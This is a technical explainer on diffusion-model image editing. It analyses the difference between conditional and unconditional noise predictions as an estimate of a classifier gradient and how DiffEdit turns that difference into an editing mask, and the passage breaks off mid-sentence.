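# The difference between conditional and unconditional diffusion predictions as a signal of meaning in image editing

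## How a diffusion model predicts noise with and without a prompt

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. Users usually steer the process with a condition, either a class label ("malamute") or a text prompt. The same network can also run with an empty condition, so it can give two predictions of the noise in any noisy image, one conditional and one unconditional. The two rarely agree exactly. The prediction difference, written $\Delta\epsilon$, is the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one.

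Image generators use the difference between a diffusion model's noise predictions with and without a prompt to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. Image-editing researchers have since used it to find the part of a picture that a prompt concerns, to drive an edit directly, and to filter the gradients of other networks. These uses assume that the difference carries the meaning of the prompt. More exactly, they assume that it approximates the gradient of a classifier, which is the direction of change that makes the prompt a more probable description of the image. It is much less clear whether the difference carries only that meaning.

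### Adding noise and predicting it

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They define 1,000 noise levels. A noisy image at level $t$ is a weighted sum:

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with an independent value for every pixel and colour channel, and the weights satisfy $a_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. On their schedule, the weight of the image falls to about 0.28 by level 500 and to less than 0.01 by level 1,000, where almost only noise remains. The formula gives the noisy image at any level directly, so training can skip the steps in between.

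At each training step, the program picks an image, a random noise level $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$. It mixes the noise into the image at that level to get $x_t$, and passes $x_t$ and $t$ to the network $\epsilon_\theta$. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the true and predicted noise, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. Ho and colleagues also tried networks that predict other quantities, but noise prediction with this plain squared error gave their best images.

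Predicting noise may sound like a strange skill for an image generator. But $x_t$ is known, so any estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture underneath:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{a_t}$$

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) rewrites the true and predicted noise in terms of the true and predicted clean image. The error in the noise then differs from the error in the clean image only by the factor $a_t/\sigma_t$, and a network can predict the noise well only if it has learned a good deal about what images look like. At high noise levels, many different images could have produced the same $x_t$. Their average minimizes the squared error, so the network's estimate of the clean image is blurry.

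That is why generation takes many steps. The original sampler removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise. Their sampler, DDIM, takes this step:

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

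At each step, a denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) estimates the clean image, then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the next lower noise level. It can also skip levels, which made sampling 10 to 50 times faster in tests. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) points out that the initial noise alone determines the final image, because no randomness enters after the start. Editing depends heavily on this property.

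Most current models work on latents instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latents), and its decoder turns the grid back into a nearly identical picture. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise in that grid. Each position in the grid stands for a patch of the image, which is 8 by 8 pixels in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model of this kind.

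### One network, two predictions

A conditional diffusion model takes one more input, $c$, and its noise prediction is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. For text, Rombach and colleagues use a separate encoder to turn the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Cross-attention layers in the network then combine these vectors at each image position, with weights that depend on what the position contains. Training is the same as before, except that each image is paired with its label or caption.

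This gives only the conditional prediction. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained the same network to make the unconditional prediction too, by replacing the condition with an empty token, $\varnothing$, with a fixed probability during training. This took a one-line change to the training code. They tested probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on small images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object class. A probability of 0.5 did worst throughout, while 0.1 and 0.2 did about equally well. They concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small share of the network's capacity. Because the probability is usually set low, the unconditional prediction in the subtraction is trained on far fewer examples than the conditional one.

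At sampling time the two predictions go into the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction difference, and $s$ is the guidance scale. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a scale above 1 goes past it. Ho and Salimans start from the conditional prediction and add the difference with weight $w$, so $s = w + 1$. Stable Diffusion is commonly run with $s = 7.5$.

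By the formula for $\hat{x}_0$, the prediction difference equals $-a_t/\sigma_t$ times the difference between two estimates of the clean image, one made with the prompt and one without. If the prompt is "a dog", the first estimate looks more like a dog than the second. Guidance exaggerates the difference between them.

Slightly amplifying the difference between the two predictions can improve the generated images. In the paper that introduced this method, Ho and Salimans report an FID of 7.27 at a scale of 1, 2.43 at a scale of 1.3 and 21.53 at a scale of 5 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of network features in a set of generated images with those in a set of real ones, and lower is better. The Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can assign confidently to a class, rose from 82 to 158 to 421 at these three scales.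 Strong guidance thus gives images that are easy to recognise but less varied as a set. It also produced saturated colours, a side effect unrelated to the meaning of a label like "malamute".

The other drawback is the extra computation, since each step needs two passes through the network, one with the condition and one without. Ho and Salimans note that a fair comparison at equal speed with an earlier model, which took its guidance from a separate classifier, would give their own model half as many steps. At that setting, their model scored slightly worse on FID.

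### Editing a real image

Generation starts from pure noise, whereas editing starts from a photograph. The user supplies a target prompt describing the desired image and sometimes a source prompt describing the original. The photograph then has to enter the denoising process at some noise level, and there are two common ways to do this.

The simpler method is to add random noise and then denoise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) did this with crude paintings made of coloured strokes. The noise hid the brushwork but left the layout, and the model filled in realistic detail. The main setting is the starting noise level $t_0$, from 0 (the input itself) to 1 (pure noise). More noise gave more realistic images that were less faithful to the input, and values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. The original experiments used no text. With a text-conditioned model, an editor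 denoises under the target prompt, and $t_0$ controls how far the picture can move towards it. The drawback is that the model has to reinvent whatever the noise has covered, including details the editor wanted to keep.

DDIM inversion avoids the random noise by running the deterministic sampler backwards, from the photograph up to a noisy latent:

$$x_t = a_t\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1}, t-1)$$

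Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the estimate made from $x_{t-1}$. An exact reversal would need the noise prediction at $x_t$, but $x_t$ is what the step is computing, so the method uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead. The two predictions are close when the steps are small. Running the sampler forwards again under the same condition returns nearly the same photograph, and running it under a target prompt gives an edited photograph that starts from the same encoded content.

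Guidance disrupts this because editors typically invert at a scale of 1. If they then sample at 7.5, every step adds 6.5 times the prediction difference, which the inversion never included, and the path drifts away from the photograph. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) says that the guidance scale amplifies reconstruction errors. The usual fix, null-text inversion, optimises the embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the guided path matches the inverted one. Negative-prompt inversion, which *DIA* (2025) describes alongside null-text inversion, replaces the empty prompt with the source prompt. Both methods change the unconditional side of the subtraction. With negative-prompt inversion, for example, the guidance term in the edit is a target prediction minus a source prediction.

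Some repairs leave the empty prompt unchanged. EDICT makes the inversion mathematically exact but takes about twice the computing time, according to the survey *Image Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025). In *Direct Inversion*, Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) run a source branch and a target branch side by side. At each step they measure how far the source branch has drifted from the inverted path and add the deviation back to that branch only. Their method took 28 seconds per image, compared with 148 for null-text inversion.

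### Matching the prompt and preserving the image

An editor wants the result to match the target prompt and also to keep everything else. Returning the photograph untouched achieves the second aim perfectly and fails the first. Generating a new image from the prompt does the opposite, and every real method sits somewhere in between. Besides FID, four measures are in common use for saying where:

- LPIPS is a distance between two images in the features of a deep network, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, calibrated on human judgments of similarity; lower means more alike.
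- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of two images; 1 means identical.
- DINO similarity compares two images in the features of DINO, a vision network that learned without labels; higher means more alike in content and layout.
- CLIP score, as *CLIPScore* (2021) defines it, is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between an image and a text in the shared feature space of the CLIP network, with negative values set to zero; higher means a better match. Many papers report the similarity on another scale.

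Ju and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing the two aims directly. It has 700 images and covers ten kinds of edit, from changing an object to changing the style. Annotators hand-marked the region that each edit should touch, so preservation can be judged by how much the image changes outside that region. The rows below differ mainly in how the photograph was inverted. Four use the same editing method, Prompt-to-Prompt, which carries the source image's attention maps into the edit. The last uses proximal guidance, which confines the edit to places where the change is large.

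| Inversion | Editing method | LPIPS outside the region (lower is better) | SSIM outside the region (higher is better) | CLIP similarity inside the region (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.209 | 0.711 | 22.44 |
| Null-text | Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.061 | 0.841 | 21.86 |
| Direct Inversion | Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.055 | 0.848 | 22.10 |
| EDICT | Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.037 | 0.866 | 20.32 |
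| Null-text | Proximal guidance | 0.033 | 0.870 | 20.23 |

Plain DDIM inversion matches the prompt best but damages the background most, while the two methods that protect the background best match the prompt worst. The two goals don't always conflict, since Direct Inversion does better than null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt in all three columns. Some of the damage therefore came from inversion errors rather than the edit itself.

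Better inversion can remove only the errors that inversion introduces. It does not show which changes belong to the requested meaning and which are by-products. Suppose the edit turns a cat on a sofa into a dog. The muzzle, ears and shadow have to change, but the sofa should keep its colour. It is less clear whether the animal's pose and fur colour should change, and a hand-drawn region does not help because both lie inside it. A higher CLIP score does not settle the matter either, since it is one number for the whole picture and does not show which changes raised it. The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions has a similar limitation, because it contains everything that differs between the two estimates of the image, whatever the reason.

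## Why the difference estimates the gradient of log p(c|x)

If a diffusion model predicted noise perfectly, the difference between its conditional and unconditional predictions, divided by $-\sigma_t$, would equal the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises the probability of the condition fastest. The result follows from Bayes' rule and one property of Gaussian noise. Trained networks only approximate it, and some of their errors matter more for interpreting the difference as a signal than for generating images.

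### From noise predictions to a gradient

The difference is related to the gradient of log p(c|x) through the score, which is the gradient, with respect to the image, of the log-density of noisy images at a given noise level. The score points towards regions where noisy images are more common.

Take one clean image $x_0$. The noisy versions of it form a Gaussian cloud centred on $a_t x_0$, and the gradient of the log-density of that cloud at $x_t$ is $-(x_t - a_t x_0)/\sigma_t^2$, or $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, however. The score of the whole collection is the average of these gradients, weighted by how probable each clean image is given $x_t$:

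$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]}{\sigma_t}$$

Training pushes the network towards the average noise given $x_t$, because that prediction has the smallest squared error. An ideal noise prediction therefore equals $-\sigma_t$ times the score. The same argument applies to the conditional prediction when restricted to images with the condition $c$. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) shows that when training randomly drops the condition, the best possible outputs are still exactly the conditional and unconditional scores.

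Bayes' rule then does the rest:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(c\mid x_t) &= \frac{p(x_t\mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x_t)}\\[4pt]
\log p(c\mid x_t) &= \log p(x_t\mid c) + \log p(c) - \log p(x_t)\\[4pt]
\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t) &= \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)\\[4pt]
&= -\frac{\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)}{\sigma_t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The term $\log p(c)$ drops out in the third line because the overall probability of the condition does not depend on the image. The last line replaces each score with its noise prediction. Ho and Salimans call the $p(c\mid x_t)$ obtained this way an implicit classifier, since nobody trained a classifier to produce it.

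The minus sign appears because predicted noise points away from likely images, while the score points towards them. Moving against $\Delta\epsilon$ therefore makes the image fit the condition better. Guidance adds a multiple of $\Delta\epsilon$ to the predicted noise, and the sampler then subtracts that noise, so the two signs cancel. *Deconstructing Guidance* (Jeong, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) states the relation as a proportionality and omits the minus sign, which reverses the vector's direction but doesn't change its size. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) compares $\Delta\epsilon$ with the gradient of another classifier's loss. The comparison is sound because a loss falls as the probability rises, so both vectors carry the minus sign.

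The formula concerns the noisy image $x_t$, not the clean one. Here $p(c\mid x_t)$ is the probability that a noisy image came from a clean image with label $c$. At high noise levels it stays close to the overall frequency of the label, whatever the picture shows. Ho and Salimans point out that the older method of guiding with a separate classifier could not use an ordinary pre-trained one, because the classifier had to be trained on noisy images. In a latent diffusion model, $x_t$ is a noisy latent, and the gradient is defined on the latent grid.

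Flow models, which predict a velocity instead of noise, give the same gradient with a different factor. They usually mix image and noise as $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and predict $v=\epsilon-x_0$. The noise is then $x_t+(1-t)v$, so the difference in predicted noise is $(1-t)$ times the difference in predicted velocity. The gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ is therefore $-(1-t)/t$ times the velocity difference.

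### The same difference as a shift in the clean image

Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, turns a score into an average of the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)}{a_t}$$

Writing it once with the condition and once without, and subtracting, gives

$$\hat{x}_0(c)-\hat{x}_0(\varnothing)=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{a_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

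So the direction that makes the condition more probable is also the direction in which the condition moves the estimate of the clean image.

The link between this shift and $\Delta\epsilon$ follows algebraically from the formula for $\hat{x}_0$. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) note in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that this kind of conversion holds for any pair of predictions, exact or learned. But the shift is proportional to the gradient of a log-probability only if both predictions are ideal. With a badly trained model, the difference still measures how far the prompt moves the model's estimate, though the movement may not be towards the thing the prompt names.

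### Two classes on a line

To see what the gradient measures, suppose an "image" is a single number drawn from one of two equally common classes, −1 and +1. Each class is a Gaussian with variance 0.25 and a mean equal to its label. The noisy image is $x_t=x_0+\sigma\epsilon$ with $\sigma=1$, so each noisy class is a Gaussian with variance $0.25+1=1.25$.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class +1 as $1/(1+e^{-1.6x})$, where $1.6$ is the distance between the means divided by the noisy variance. Differentiating the logarithm gives

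$$\nabla_x\log p(+1\mid x)=1.6\,\big[1-p(+1\mid x)\big]$$

| Noisy image $x$ | Probability of class +1 | Noise prediction with the label | Noise prediction without it | Gradient of $\log p(+1\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | −1.60 | −0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| +1 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| +3 | 0.99 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0.01 |

The gradient of $\log p(c|x)$ gives the relative rate of change of $p(c|x)$. At $x=-1$, a gradient of 1.33 means that increasing $x$ by 0.1 multiplies the probability of class +1 by about 1.14, from 16.8% to 19.2%. Without noise, an image at $x=-1$ would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of belonging to class +1, compared with about 1 in 6 with noise.

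Because $a_t$ and $\sigma$ both equal 1 here, the last column is also the shift in the estimate of the clean image. At $x=-1$, the best estimate is −0.73 without the label and +0.60 with it. At $x=+3$, the estimates are 1.39 and 1.40, so the label adds almost nothing. Both noise predictions are large there because there is a lot of noise to remove, but they are nearly equal, so they almost cancel when subtracted.

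The difference therefore measures what the image still lacks, and it shrinks once the class is present. A small difference in one part of the image can mean either that the prompt is unrelated to that part or that the part already matches the prompt.

Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive the same result in any number of dimensions. For two equally common Gaussian classes centred at $+m$ and $-m$, with noisy variance $v$ in every direction, the gradient for the class at $+m$ is

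$$\frac{m}{v}\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{x\cdot m}{v}\right)\right]$$

The gradient always points along the line joining the two class means. The means can differ in anything that tends to accompany the label, as well as in what the label means. If we add a second number to the example for background brightness, with an average of −0.5 in class −1 and +0.5 in class +1 and the same variance as before, the gradient at the midpoint is 0.8 for the object and 0.4 for the background. A bright background is evidence for class +1 in that collection of images, so even a perfect prediction difference would include a change in the background.

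With more than two classes, the unconditional score is a weighted average of the class scores, and the weights are the probabilities of the classes given $x_t$. Writing $k$ for the possible classes, this gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)=\sum_k p(k\mid x_t)\,\big[\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid k)\big]$$

The gradient is an average contrast between the requested class and its competitors, with each competitor weighted by how plausible it is given the noisy image. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues use this to explain why, in high dimensions, the guidance term vanishes during generation. A sample's class is settled at some noise level, and the competitors then lose their weight. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) reports a result consistent with this in trained one-dimensional models with classes at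 −1 and +1. Strong guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between the classes, where the label is most uncertain.

In editing, the image already has a class, which may differ from the target, as when a photograph of a cat is edited toward "dog". At low noise nearly all the weight falls on "cat", so the formula predicts a strong difference, close to the full contrast between the dog score and the cat score. The difference does not fade as it does in generation. But training pairs each image with its own label, so it never includes a lightly noised cat photograph labelled "dog". The network's conditional prediction there is an extrapolation, and the ideal formula does not guarantee that it will be accurate.

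### Comparing two prompts directly

Editors often have a source prompt as well as a target prompt. Subtracting the two conditional predictions cancels the unconditional density:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid \text{target})}{p(x_t\mid \text{source})}=-\frac{\epsilon(x_t,t,\text{target})-\epsilon(x_t,t,\text{source})}{\sigma_t}$$

This is the gradient of a log-likelihood ratio. It points in the direction that makes the noisy image more likely under the target prompt relative to the source prompt. Jeong and colleagues analyse this form.

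Subtracting the scores for two prompts gives a quite different result in the one-dimensional example. The score of class +1 is $-(x-1)/1.25$ and that of class −1 is $-(x+1)/1.25$, so their difference is 1.6 at every $x$. At $x=+3$, where the image almost certainly belongs to class +1, the gradient of $\log p(+1\mid x)$ has fallen to 0.01, but the two-prompt gradient is still 1.6. A probability cannot rise above 1, so its logarithm flattens out. The two-prompt difference is instead the gradient of the log odds of one class against the other, which have no upper limit and here increase at the same rate for every $x$.

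The two-prompt difference therefore measures how far apart the two descriptions are at this image, not how much of the target is missing. The gradient is constant only because the classes have equal variance. With unequal variances it changes with $x$, but it still need not vanish once the edit is complete, so an editing method that runs until the difference is near zero could continue long after that point.

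Its size has a simple formula. For class means $d$ apart, each class with variance $s^2$, the gradient is $d/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives the size of the prediction difference:

$$|\Delta\epsilon|=\frac{d\,\sigma}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching expression for the gap between class scores in many dimensions. With $d=2$ and $s=0.5$, the size of the prediction difference is 0.77 at $\sigma=0.1$, 2.00 at $\sigma=0.5$, 1.60 at $\sigma=1$ and 0.40 at $\sigma=5$. It peaks at $d/(2s)$, when the noise matches the spread of the classes ($\sigma=s$). The shift in the clean image is $\sigma$ times this difference, or $d\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, and grows steadily with the noise toward the full distance $d$.

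The same pair of prompts on the same image can thus give a large or a small difference, depending on the noise level and the units. The difference is also larger for two classes with a small spread $s$ than for two with a large spread whose means are equally far apart. This is partly why Jeong and colleagues treat the size of the difference as a sign of the scale of an edit.

Handke and colleagues studied when a sample settles on a class during generation. At high noise the class scores are nearly the same, and at low noise the losing classes have no probability left, so the class is decided at noise levels in between. They found such intermediate windows in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in EDM2-XS, a small model trained on ImageNet. When the signal is the difference between predictions for two prompts, only the high-noise limit applies, because the subtraction isn't weighted by class probabilities.

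### When no function has this gradient

Ho and Salimans give the ideal formula but warn that a trained model does not satisfy it, first because the two predictions come from an unconstrained neural network. Adding up the slope of a true gradient field around any closed loop gives zero, just as a walk that ends where it began has no net climb. Equivalently, the effect of pixel $j$ on component $i$ must equal the effect of pixel $i$ on component $j$. The usual architecture does not enforce this, so the learned difference may not be the gradient of any classifier, or of any other function.

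Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, tested this on a small diffusion model of handwritten digits. They added up the learned score along closed loops through noisy images, including some loops designed to stay where noisy images normally fall, and the totals were not zero. They also compared the cross-effects of randomly chosen pixels, using 256 samples at each noise level, and these did not match. A latent version of the model failed both tests, and they saw similar behaviour on small colour photographs, although the models still generated good images.

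The non-gradient part of the network's output should be zero in principle, but its actual size depends on the case. On simulated data from physics, *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) reports a non-gradient part orders of magnitude smaller than that of a random field, but well above the numerical floor. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) splits the training error into a gradient part and a rotating remainder. The remainder is zero at best, but finite training leaves some of it. *Score Shocks* (2026) likewise attributes the non-gradient part to approximation, discretization or modelling error. The network could be built so that its output is always a gradient. *Give Me a Brake!* (2026) notes that this constraint does not worsen the optimum, and cites an experiment by Salimans and Ho in which constrained networks matched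 unconstrained ones of comparable design.

This problem is less serious for sampling. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) proves that a field can generate exactly the right distribution without being a gradient. The part of the field that is not a gradient can move individual images around without changing how many end up in each place.

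Good samples do not prove that the difference is accurate enough to use as a signal. An editing method reads the vector at one noisy image, position by position, and that vector includes the rotating part. Subtraction could also increase the relative error, because the two predictions are usually close, and an error that is small relative to either of them may be large relative to their difference. Some of the error probably cancels, since both predictions come from the same network. Vuong and colleagues tested single predictions, not differences, so their results do not show how much error remains after subtraction.

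However, few uses of the signal require the learned vector to be the gradient of a function. Marking the region to edit, or checking whether another gradient points roughly the same way, only requires the vector to be close to the true gradient. But if the vector is not the gradient of any function, an editor can't add up differences along a path from the original to the edited image and treat the total as the change in $\log p(c\mid x)$, because the total depends on the path. Passing the loop test would not make the vector accurate either, since a network can output the exact gradient of the wrong function.

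### When the implicit classifier is a poor one

Ho and Salimans also warn that a classifier derived from a generative model by Bayes' rule may be inaccurate. They cite earlier findings that classifiers trained directly on labels generally outperform derived ones, even when the generative model has exactly the right form. When the form is wrong, as they expect for images, the derived classifier has no guarantees at all.

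Metzer and colleagues identify one way the implicit classifier can fail to behave like a probability. In a consistent model, the unconditional distribution is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how common each condition is. Training does not force the two predictions to agree in this way, and when they don't, the implicit classifier is only a ratio of two likelihoods.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the conditional prediction is perfect, but the unconditional one is based on a variance of 0.5 for each class instead of the true 0.25. At $x=+3$, the true gradient for class +1 is 0.01, but the difference between the two predictions is −0.24, which pulls the image back towards the centre of its class. The image is already in the right class, so this pull has nothing to do with choosing between the classes. It arises because the two predictions are based on different amounts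 of variation within each class. Such faults are plausible in practice because the unconditional prediction is usually trained on only a small share of the examples.

A two-prompt difference avoids this particular fault, since the unconditional prediction cancels. It remains exposed to errors in the two conditional predictions.

Some evidence suggests that trained models come reasonably close to the ideal. Metzer and colleagues use the known identity that, for exact predictions, half the squared shift in the clean image, averaged over noisy images of the condition and accumulated over noise levels, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditional and unconditional distributions. This divergence measures how much the condition narrows down the possible images. They computed this total for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found 4.0 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for "a photo of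 an animal", 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever.

They then counted how many photographs in COCO, a large annotated collection, matched each of 41 prompts. The fitted line should rise by 0.69 nats each time the share of matching photographs halves, and it rose by about 0.63. After allowing for a constant offset, which they attribute to the model's different training images, about three quarters of the prompts lay within the fit's tolerance band. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, two models with different architectures agreed to within one nat on 99 of them.

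These totals over whole images and all noise levels suggest that the difference is about the right size overall. Metzer and colleagues also found that the implicit classifier recognises real photographs far above chance. Neither result shows that the vector is right at a particular position in a particular picture, which is what most editing methods need. Of the caveats that apply to sampling, this one applies most fully when the difference is used as a signal of meaning.

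### Problems that belong to the sampler

Some objections to guidance do not apply to the signal itself. At each noise level, the guided score at scale $s$ is the score of a density proportional to $p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)^s$, which favours images that the implicit classifier confidently assigns to $c$. Guided sampling generally does not draw from that density. Metzer and colleagues explain that sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then sharpening, so the densities at successive noise levels do not form a single diffusion process.

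Zhao and Schwing raise a related doubt about the step-by-step derivation of classifier guidance. In their one-dimensional tests, a trained conditional model and an unconditional model combined with a classifier followed different paths from the same starting noise. Both problems arise when a sampler chains many steps together. Bayes' rule holds separately at every noise level, so a difference taken at a single level has neither problem. But a method that applies the difference repeatedly to make an edit also chains steps, so it faces the same problems as a sampler.

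### Is guidance an adversarial attack?

Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, which is also how one builds an adversarial change, one that alters the classifier's output but not what a person sees. FID and the Inception score both depend on a classifier's network, so classifier guidance might improve them just by making adversarial changes. For this reason, Ho and Salimans stress that their method, classifier-free guidance, is different. It improved the same measures with no classifier gradient in the formula, and they say its steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all" because the learned predictions are not gradient fields.

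Computing $\Delta\epsilon$ doesn't involve an image classifier, so the blind spots of any particular classifier can't directly affect it. This makes the difference useful as a check on other networks.

The point about gradient fields is harder to accept. Farid and colleagues base their method on the observation that a classifier's gradient and the prediction difference both estimate $\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)$, and comparing the two would make little sense if they did not resemble each other. It is also unclear why a rotating remainder should protect against anything. Better training shrinks the remainder and brings the difference closer to the exact gradient of the implicit classifier, and it would be odd if that made the method more adversarial.

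If $p(c\mid x_t)$ were exact, raising it would mean moving towards noisy images that more often come from pictures with the label $c$, and there would be no error to exploit. The protection therefore depends on how well the diffusion model has learned the distribution of images. A trained model makes errors, and an edit that follows the difference for many steps can reach images where the model is wrong, much as an adversarial attack does with a classifier. Computing the difference once, on a photograph with fresh random noise added, is safer because the input has not been optimised in a way that could exploit the model's errors.

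## Finding the region to edit from the difference

The prediction difference can mark the region to edit as long as it is large where the picture must change and small elsewhere, whatever its exact direction. *DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to compute a mask from the prompts, then edits inside the mask, starting from the original content. Earlier methods for repainting part of a picture required the user to draw a mask and discarded whatever lay under it, so turning a dog into a cat could also change the animal's colour and pose. SDEdit needed no mask but tended to alter the whole picture.

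### Turning two noise predictions into a mask

DiffEdit makes the mask in six steps:

1. Add random noise to the photograph, at half of the full strength.
2. Predict the noise twice, once under the target prompt and once under the source prompt or the empty prompt.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other and take the absolute value at each position.
4. Limit extreme values, and average the results over ten different draws of noise.
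5. Rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1.
6. Mark every position above 0.5.

For Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512 pixels, the mask is a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Couairon and colleagues found that it generally covers somewhat more than the region that needs editing. They regard this as an advantage because it lets the new content blend into its surroundings.

Suppose a photograph of a horse has only four positions, the source prompt is "horse", and the target prompt is "zebra". The numbers below are invented and use two noise draws instead of ten. The last two columns show two ways of rescaling.

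| Position | Difference, first draw | Difference, second draw | Average absolute difference | Divided by three times the mean | Smallest set to 0, largest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Fence | −0.04 | +0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Body | +0.46 | +0.34 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Legs | −0.20 | −0.28 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The first rule marks only the body, while the second marks the body and the legs. Implementations use both because the paper gives no formula for limiting extreme values or rescaling. Hugging Face's *DiffEdit* documents a version that an outside contributor wrote for Diffusers, a widely used library of diffusion models. That version caps the map at three times the mean by default. The source code in MindSpore Lab's *DiffEdit*, a port of that version, divides the capped map by the cap and keeps positions above 0.5. *Implementing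 DiffEdit* (2024), a personal reimplementation, trims values more than one standard deviation above the mean and then uses the second rule.

Because absolute values are taken before averaging, random disagreement between the two predictions never averages out completely, and it raises the whole map a little. The two sky values, for example, have opposite signs, so their signed average would be only 0.01, but the average of their absolute values is 0.04. But taking absolute values first also keeps changes whose sign varies with the noise, such as stripes that could fall in different places.

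The absolute value also removes the direction of the edit, so swapping the two prompts leaves the mask unchanged if the noise is the same. Hugging Face nevertheless recommends swapping them in the mask step to reverse an edit from "cat" to "dog".

### What happens with an irrelevant prompt

Both rescaling rules are relative, so the masks would be exactly the same if every difference in the table were a hundred times smaller. For the same reason, the guidance scale normally has no effect on the mask. MindSpore Lab's port computes both predictions at a scale of 7.5. When both use the same empty prompt, the unconditional parts cancel and leave 7.5 times the plain difference, and the rescaling divides out the 7.5.

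Now suppose the prompt has nothing to do with the picture, and the four average differences are 0.010, 0.012, 0.009 and 0.010. The Diffusers rule cuts at half of three times the mean, or 1.5 times the mean, which is about 0.015 here, so it marks nothing. The second rule still marks one position, because the largest value always becomes 1.

An empty mask is correct here, but the Diffusers rule produces it only because the map is nearly even. If the weak signal is concentrated in one place, as in 0.002, 0.002, 0.010 and 0.002, the rule marks that place just as it would mark a strong signal, because the code never compares the mean with a fixed value. The mask therefore shows where the difference is concentrated, but not whether it is large enough to justify an edit.

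The rule also limits the mask's size. If every marked position exceeds 1.5 times the mean, the marked positions must make up less than two thirds of the picture. With the default settings, the mask can't cover all of a background that fills 80% of the picture, even if the prompt asks for a new one.

### Editing inside the mask

DiffEdit next applies DDIM inversion to the photograph with an empty prompt and stores the noisy latent $x_t$ at each noise level. The user chooses the maximum noise level. The encoding ratio is this level as a fraction of the full range, and higher ratios allow stronger edits.

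The method then denoises under the target prompt. After each step, it combines the edited latent $y_t$ with the stored one:

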